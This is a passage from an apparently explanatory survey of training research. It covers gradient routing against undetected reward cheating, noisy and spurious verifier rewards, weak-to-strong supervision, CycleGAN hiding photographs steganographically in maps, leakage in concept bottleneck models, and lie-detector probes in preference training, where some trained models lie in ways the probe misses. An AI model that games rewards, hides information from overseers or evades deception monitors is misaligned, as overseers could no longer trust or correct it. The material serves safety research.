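The 8-billion-weight result is not good evidence for absorption, because undetected kinds of cheating never became common in training. The model was already being rewarded for one kind of cheating, so there was little pressure to find others. In some smaller environments undetected cheating did persist, and routing still worked. Ward and colleagues separate two possible reasons for this, which the original definition of absorption combines. Updates from undetected cheating may shrink, as in the two-weight example, or a larger share of each update may go to the removable weights. They call their evidence for the second effect weak, and in exploratory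 tests they did not see the strong separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

### Entanglement, lost performance and missing categories

Routing can't separate capabilities that depend on the same features. General biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm another. At best, routing reduces the damage to the capability being kept. The virology and Wikipedia figures show how large that damage can be.

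Developers can adjust that trade-off. In a small story-writing model, Roland and colleagues varied how often labelled text could also update the shared weights. When it never could, the model without its modules performed on the removed topics like an ordinary model 69% of the way through training, and in general like one 90% of the way through. When it always could, these figures rose to 89% and 97%. Useful features can also end up in the region and disappear when developers remove it. Routing doesn't change the reward, so it can't help when cheating completely replaces honest attempts at the task. In one sorting environment, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, so training had no honest solutions to reinforce.

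Labels that miss a whole category are a more serious problem than labels missing at random, because the region may never learn the features that category uses. Ward and colleagues tested this in arithmetic tasks where a model with 135 million weights earned extra reward for filler words such as "indeed" and "actually". Routing eliminated the filler when the monitor recognised "indeed" but missed answers that used only the other words. When they swapped what the monitor could and could not detect, the model used filler in about 60% of its answers even after they deleted the region. Routing still mostly worked after the same kind of swap in two question-answering environments, which Ward and colleagues attributed to the monitor still detecting a substantial share of the cheating. A developer who doesn't know what the monitor misses cannot measure that share.

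## Weak labels and random rewards: drawing out what a model already knows

Suppose a model learns from yes-or-no labels, coded as 1 and 0, and 30% of them are wrong. If the labeller flips labels at random, the average label is 0.7 for inputs whose true label is 1 and 0.3 for inputs whose true label is 0. A model that minimises squared error learns these averages, and rounding each one to the nearer label gives the right answer every time. Suppose instead that the labeller is always wrong on a recognisable 30% of inputs, such as questions that contain a negation, and right on the rest. The best-fitting model reproduces these errors and is right only 70% of the time. More data averages out random errors but makes systematic ones easier to learn. The monitor in the gradient routing experiments made a systematic error when it missed filler words, and so does a lie detector with a blind spot.

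The same difference appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If both errors are random, right answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

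$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Flipping 30% of rewards reduces $J$ from 1 to 0.4, so training pushes in the same direction but less strongly. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, training still raised Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it to 75.85%. With 50% flipped, where $J$ is zero, the model learned nothing. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

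Systematic errors can do far more damage. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The trained model ended with 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned, so even an error that is rare at first can come to dominate the model's answers.

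### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model can do better than the labels it learns from. They worked at OpenAI and were thinking of future systems whose work humans cannot fully check. As a stand-in, they had small models supervise larger ones:

1. Fine-tune (train further) a small pretrained model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
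2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to serve as a ceiling.

Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. With models from the GPT-4 family, the PGR on 22 language tasks was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it was usually about 10%.

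The supervisors' errors were systematic, and the students copied some of them. Burns and colleagues expect students with unlimited data to copy them. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Actual agreement was often higher, so the students must have shared some of the errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added 15 points to the PGR, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

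But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite their greater capacity. Pretraining had probably given them good features for the task and poorer ones for predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used this by adding a confidence loss, a term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the label. It raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but slightly hurt smaller students.

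Most of this looks like eliciting, meaning that training made the models use more of the structure they already had from pretraining. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. But fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answer easier to read from the students' activations, even though their outputs still copied some of the labels' flaws. A probe fitted with correct labels to the original model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After fine-tuning on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, not far below the 82% from fine-tuning on correct labels.

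Human supervisors may be a harder case. Language models learn from human text, so they may have good features for human mistakes as well, which would make those mistakes easier to copy.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct labels altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with each of several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

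| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the incorrect labels were close to the right answer, so they still rewarded largely sound reasoning. Some may have been right. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and colleagues built labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were correct.

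The results depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models usually stayed the same or got worse with spurious rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 60.9% of those right and 28% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

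Interventions support this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate when it reasoned in words than in code, and nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to words.

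But writing code can't be the only habit involved. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model that almost never wrote code gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle.

Random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does most confidently, because of a bias that Shao and colleagues found in clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should push each answer up as often as down, since GRPO, the algorithm used here, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers. Clipping ignores further downward pushes once a token's probability has fallen below 0.8 times its earlier value, and further upward pushes once it has risen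 above 1.2 times that value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only block its falls. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and there is little net push.

Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though individual runs rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes outputs more predictable but found that this alone doesn't improve performance. They propose that accurate models improve because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

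### Leaked problems and low baselines

MATH-500 was a poor test for Qwen because pretraining had evidently included many of its problems, probably with their solutions. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a more recent set of problems, neither model reproduced any of the endings. Shao and colleagues found a consistent result on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The spurious and weak rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

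Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance. They conclude that spurious rewards had led Qwen to recall memorised answers.

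Low starting scores also inflated many reported gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had seriously understated how well the original models performed. In quite a few cases, the original model did better than the trained one when evaluated properly. Formatting accounts for much of this. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the official chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, close to the 21.4 points gained from random rewards.

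### One model at different stages of pretraining

Leaked problems don't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and snapshots of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. They trained each snapshot further with either correct or random rewards.

An early snapshot of the model gained about half a point from either correct or random rewards. The snapshot from the end of pretraining solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points to that on average, while random rewards added 4.3. The next snapshot came from early in mid-training, a stage with more selective and task-focused data. It started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

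That last figure is fragile. It came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training snapshots, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Averages are also a fairer measure than the best runs. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but selecting runs by their test scores adds that information.

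To test the explanation that accurate models simply have fewer wrong answers to reward, Mao and colleagues trained two snapshots, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier snapshot, the earlier snapshot gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later snapshot, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The gains therefore depended on both the quality of the answers and something already present in the model trained on them.

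The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, but without it no run went above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught the model any mathematics, so the successful runs must have drawn on abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may only reflect a better way of choosing each next word.

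These results can be reconciled with those of Wu and colleagues. Random rewards favour behaviour that is already likely, which helps when that behaviour is right. It may be right because the model memorised the answer or because it learned a method in pretraining that works on new problems. Qwen's memorised answers to MATH-500 had high probabilities, but a typical token in the long calculations had a probability of about 0.5.

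### Telling building from eliciting

A higher score can't show whether training built new structure. If a prompt alone or random rewards produce the same gain, the structure was already there. Another test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Training that raises the 5% to 90% greatly improves the single-attempt score but adds almost nothing at 100 attempts.

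*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to models trained with correct rewards. The trained models did better than the original models at small $k$, but the original models overtook them at larger $k$ on every benchmark. In those experiments, even correct rewards mostly made existing solutions more frequent, and the trained models lost some of the rarer ones.

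The results on clean arithmetic problems suggest the opposite. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the model combining single steps it could already do into longer calculations. But 16 attempts can easily miss a rare solution. If the original model finds a solution 1% of the time, all 16 attempts would miss it in 85% of cases.

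Internal measurements can help, but they cover only the property measured. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Fine-tuning on weak labels, by contrast, did change what a probe could read.

The OLMo snapshots suggest that the difference between building an ability and eliciting one can be a matter of degree. Correct rewards improved the snapshot from the end of pretraining far more than random ones did, so the information in the reward was essential. But the same correct rewards barely improved the early snapshot, so they could not supply whatever pretraining had added in between. Reinforcement learning may have built a working method from parts the model already had but could not yet combine reliably.

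In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend random rewards as a routine control. If random rewards produce the same gain as a checker's rewards, the gain is not evidence that the model learned anything from the checker's judgements.

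## Image translation and concept bottlenecks: information hidden in the representation

In modular addition, where weight decay helped, a network can fit every training label by actually adding. In two older cases from computer vision, the intended solution could not fully satisfy the loss, because the intended representation had no room for some of the information that a low loss required. The networks learned to carry that information in a form that people could not see.

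### Photographs hidden in street maps

CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating images from one style to another, learns from unpaired examples. To translate between aerial photographs and street maps, it needs a collection of each, but no photograph has to come with its own map. It trains a network $F$ that turns photographs into maps and a network $G$ that turns maps into photographs. For each style, another network called a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while $F$ and $G$ learn to fool it. With only the discriminators, $F$ could produce a realistic map of the wrong place. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip:

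$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map. $F$ was meant to keep the information about the photograph in the map's visible content, such as the positions of roads and buildings.

A street map with no hidden information doesn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the photograph exactly. Suppose a photograph shows 20 roofs, each in one of four colours, and the map draws them all in the same grey. Then $4^{20}$ photographs, about a trillion, share one map. $G$ always turns the same map into the same photograph, so it can reconstruct at most one of them exactly. Picking out the right one takes another $\log_2 4^{20} = 40$ bits, and real photographs also differ in trees, shadows and cars. But the file that stores the map has plenty of spare room. A map of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 196,608 numbers. Changing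 one of them by a single level out of 256 can carry a bit without any visible change.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the method on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found that it hides information this way. In one test photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the reconstruction restored the dots. Amplifying the local contrast revealed fine variation in areas of the generated map that had looked plain.

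They then damaged the maps to identify the kind of signal. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

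The code was also spread across the map. When the researchers edited a tree into a photograph, the map changed far beyond the tree's location. They added a tree in a different place in each of two copies of the photograph, recorded how the map changed each time, and applied both changes to the original map. The reconstruction then contained both trees. Applying one of those changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

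Chu and colleagues could even make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice from almost any map by adding an invisible signal to the map. The signal required became weaker as training went on, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while $F$ learned to produce them. The cycle-consistency loss trains the two networks together, so they can easily learn a private code. The discriminators could have penalised the code only if they had learned to detect it.

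### Removing the hidden signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, tested two remedies. One adds weak random noise to the translated image before it is translated back, to destroy any faint code. The other adds a "guess" discriminator, which is given an image and its reconstruction and learns to tell which is the reconstruction. Because both images show the same scene, comparing them should make traces of hidden information easier to detect.

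To measure how much information was hidden in a generated map, they replaced every pixel with the nearest colour from the map's legend, which wipes out faint signals, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. A small rise means the reconstruction relied mostly on the visible map. They ran this test on the aerial photographs and on street scenes from a video game, where the "map" colours each pixel by the type of object it belongs to.

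| Method | Rise in error, street scenes | Rise in error, aerial photographs | Map accuracy, street scenes | Map accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Trained on matched pairs | – | – | 40.4% | 30.1% |

Both remedies reduced hiding considerably, although on the street scenes the researchers had also lowered the weight of the cycle-consistency loss, which may explain part of the drop. The maps improved only slightly, closing about a tenth of the gap to a model trained on matched pairs. Hiding let the network reconstruct a car perfectly even when the map had labelled it as part building and part tree. But these figures support a weaker claim than *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes when it describes CycleGAN as hiding a blueprint of the photograph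 instead of learning what the pixels represent.

The counting argument doesn't explain every case either. Bashkirova and colleagues translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another, with the same poses, background and lighting. Each image had a single correct counterpart, so no information had to be lost, yet CycleGAN still hid information. Adding noise reduced its translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. When the intended translation loses information, a network needs some substitute for it to reconstruct images accurately, but a network may learn a substitute even when nothing has to be lost, if the substitute is easier to find.

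Another approach, suggested by Chu and colleagues, is to add a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to hold information the map cannot show. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses the hidden signal to detect kinds of object that exist in only one of the two image styles, so that the network doesn't wrongly add them to translated images.

### Decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks for two tasks. One model predicted ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, from knee x-rays and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Another predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from photographs of birds and used them to choose among 200 species.

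Call the concept stage $g$ and the decision stage $f$, and let $c$ be the true concepts and $y$ the right answer. The researchers compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict $c$ from the image, and $f$ learns to predict $y$ from the true concepts. The two stages meet only after training.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns in the same way and is then fixed, and $f$ learns from the concepts that $g$ predicts.
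- **Joint:** both stages learn together by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
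| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on x-rays. It did on birds, but joint training recovered most of the difference. The bird models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong.

Koh and colleagues also simulated a human correcting the model's predicted concepts. On x-rays, replacing two concepts with their true values reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models benefited most when all ten concepts were replaced, because their decision stage had learned from true values. But in a joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. Its decision stage must have relied on something in the predictions other than whether the concepts were present.

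### How a concept score carries more than its concept

Concept models usually give each concept a soft score, such as a probability of 0.9, instead of a yes or no. Soft scores allow leakage, where a representation carries information beyond what it is supposed to express.

Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings", which is true of both. A yes-or-no value for this concept would leave the model guessing. But if $g$ gives crows a score of 0.99 and ravens 0.90, $f$ can tell them apart, and both scores still round to yes. The usual concept loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, rises by about 0.1 for each raven. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds 0.001 to the total loss. Telling the species apart can reduce the loss on the answer from 0.69, for a coin toss, to nearly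 zero. Joint training therefore strongly rewards hiding the species in the concept score. If a person "corrects" a raven's score from 0.90 to 1, the score no longer identifies the bird as a raven, and the model will probably answer crow.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by training x-ray models with only one concept at a time. Grading arthritis from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The score these models predicted for the concept evidently carried much more information than the concept itself. Independent and sequential models had errors closer to those from the true concept. Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that the concept stage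 in these models had no incentive to learn about the answer.

But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models can leak too. They trained a concept stage to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, using images that included neither. They then fixed this stage and trained a decision stage to tell odd digits from even ones using its two scores. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the true concepts couldn't help, and guessing would have been right half the time. The model was right 69% of the time. A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it inevitably carries some information about the image in general. The decision stage learned to use the information about odd and even digits in the scores, even though no training pressure had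 put it there.

Even meaningless concepts leaked information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by randomly dividing the space of possible images in two, and again predicted whether digits were even. With one concept, soft scores gave 59% accuracy and yes-or-no values gave 56%. With 100 concepts, soft scores gave 92% and yes-or-no values gave 78%. A network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99%.

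Leakage was especially strong when a necessary concept was missing. In another of their experiments, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two have the same sign half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, and a model without leakage has to guess, so it can be right at most 75% of the time. Joint models exceeded 90% accuracy. Either concept score predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, even though the numbers were independent.

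This is the same problem as in the street maps. Two yes-or-no concepts cannot convey three facts, just as a roof drawn in grey on a map cannot show the real roof's colour. In both cases the loss penalised the model for leaving out information, and the numbers used for the representation could hold more than their intended meaning.

The concept loss also acted directly on the network's internals, much like a probe used as a training loss, but it did not prevent leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains why with a distinction from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it contains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards sufficiency. A score of 0.90 for ravens satisfies it almost as well as 0.99, and the loss has no term that penalizes the extra information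 about species.

### Measuring leakage

High accuracy on concepts can't rule out leakage, so researchers have tried to measure it directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. By that measure, a model with 92% accuracy in the three-number task would have leakage of at least 17 points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether their predicted values reveal more about the answer than their true values do.

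Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a score for each concept:

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;\,y) - I(c;\,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and $I(\hat c; y)$ is how much of it the predicted concept removes. If yes and no are equally likely answers, $H(y)$ is 1 bit, so when the true concept removes 0.2 bits and the predicted one removes 0.7, the CTL score is 0.5. A companion score measures how much the predicted concepts reveal about one another. Both scores were close to zero for hard models, which are trained independently and round every concept to yes or no. Across eight datasets, models with a higher CTL score lost more accuracy when a human replaced their concepts with the true ones (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84).

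Such measures matter because ordinary tests can miss the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the answers with 100% accuracy. Replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values did not change one model's answer accuracy but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points.

In experiments that varied its likely causes, leakage increased when concepts were missing, the decision stage was too simple for the task, the concept loss had little weight, or the scores could take a wider range of values. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made training fail.

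### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding each concept to yes or no before the decision removes the small differences that carry most leaked information. But 112 yes-or-no concepts allow $2^{112}$ combinations, and eight of them are enough to distinguish 200 species. Random yes-or-no concepts still gave 78% accuracy, so rounding does not guarantee that leakage stops. Training the stages independently further protects against leakage, because the concept stage is then never trained on the answers.

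Preventing leakage can lower accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training with hard concepts reduces performance because the two stages cannot adapt to each other. Missing concepts reduce it far more. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, the best accuracy a model could reach without leakage, using the true values of the remaining concepts, fell from 100% to 84% on birds and on skin lesions, and to 66% on the 3D shapes.

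A side channel can let information outside the named concepts reach the decision, much like the proposed fourth channel in the street maps. It restores accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that it sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct the model. If the side channel also carries information about bone spurs, changing the bone-spur concept may not change the diagnosis. The extra capacity also may not hold the right information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled score to the three-number model, it did not reliably represent the missing concept, and the labelled scores kept leaking.

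*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing, and that training can make it harmless. Its method adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the decision stage to use the concepts where it can and the other activations for the rest. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations and the new loss reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved when a human corrected them. On average, about 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the new loss.

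Parisini and colleagues are more sceptical of models that allow leakage by design. They examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that the concepts contribute little to it. They also found that training with corrected concepts can teach a model to store more information about the answer in the vector for a concept's correct value than in the vector for its wrong value. Corrections then improve the answer partly because they select the vector with more information about it.

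The disagreement is partly about what the concepts are for. If a model does well when a doctor corrects its concepts, that is good evidence that the doctor can overrule it, but much weaker evidence that the listed concepts explain the diagnosis, since the model may also be using hundreds of numbers that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers when concepts are missing, and that a model restricted to the listed concepts gives the same partial explanation with much lower accuracy.

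### When bottlenecks work

Adding the missing concepts removes the pressure to leak information, but requires labelling each one for every training example. The set's coverage matters, not its size. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of robots whose type depended on known body parts. With the seven concepts that determined the type, a standard bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time, and 92.0% after a perfect human corrected its concepts. An ordinary network reached 88%. A set of twelve narrower concepts included only the foot shapes seen in training, but 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes. With that set, the model reached only 85.7% after every correction.

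Results were worse when an image model labelled the twelve concepts. Correcting the concepts then reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers only rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. Rounding didn't change any of the yes-or-no predictions, so the model must have depended on extra information leaked through the exact scores.

Imperfect corrections still help, but systematic errors in them do as much damage as systematic errors in training labels. With the seven right concepts, corrections from a simulated expert who was 80% accurate on every concept produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections did. Corrections from a language model with about the same overall accuracy produced 11%, because its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

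A good set of concepts can also make a model rely less on an unwanted shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the backgrounds predicted the concepts poorly.

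The clearest success is a task in which the concepts define the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using as concepts whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contained every digit once. A board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true, so a bottleneck that passes on only the concepts loses nothing needed for the answer. The models could pass uncertain boards to a human but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The standard bottleneck model handled 80% of the boards by itself, while an ordinary network handled 3%. With blurrier images, each concept prediction was a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept prediction rose from a quarter to more than half. The bottleneck model then handled 59% of the boards, and the ordinary network handled 4%.

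## Lie detectors in preference labelling: honesty or evasion

A probe can influence training less directly than a concept loss does, by selecting which answers an expert checks. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with a probe for lying. With the same probe, some runs produced a mostly honest model and others produced a mostly dishonest one whose lies the probe usually missed.

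Developers commonly train chatbots on preferences. A labeller picks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like that one. A labeller who can't tell that an answer is false may well prefer it, since a false answer can report success where an honest one would have to report a problem. Thorough checking is expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about this work, Cundy said that checking a single coding agent transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

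Cundy and Gleave's scheme, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), fits a probe to experts' verdicts on a small sample of answers. Experts then check only the answers that the probe flags, and cheap labellers handle the rest. Suppose a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a rough probe catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Finding enough lies to fit it takes 3,000 expert checks, and reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000. The same 18,000 checks spread at random would catch only 15% of the lies.

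### The experiment

The researchers built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each one gives a chatbot a role and several facts, including one it has a reason to hide. A user then asks a question, which is paired with two prewritten answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as a lie if it directly contradicts the facts in the conversation, regardless of what the model intends.

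The experiment had four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression, a simple linear probe, on 5% of the data. It reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, at the end of each answer.
2. Run the probe on another 90% of the data and simulate the labellers' scores. A lie that the probe misses scores 2, a truthful answer 1 and a lie that it catches −1.
3. Turn each pair of scores into a preference at random, with the probability given below.
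4. Train the model on these preferences and ask GPT-4o to judge its answers to the remaining 5% of the questions. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

The probability of preferring the lie is

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where $R$ is the score. The simulated labellers therefore preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time.

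Cundy and Gleave varied the true positive rate by moving the probe's threshold. The probe was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.993, but catching more than 99% of the lies meant flagging over 10% of the truthful answers.

The probe affected training only through the preference labels. It always read the original model's activations, even when the researchers later used it to score the trained model's answers. The trained model could therefore evade the probe only by changing the text it wrote, whereas a loss computed directly on activations can also push a model to change its internal representations.

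### Why the average catch rate misleads

If the probe catches a share $p$ of lies, a lie earns on average

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

The truth scores 1, so lying should score higher on average only if $p$ is below one third. The random preferences raise this threshold slightly, so labellers prefer the average lie to the truth when $p$ is below about 38%. The probe caught well over half of the lies in all three of the following runs, so training should have favoured honesty.

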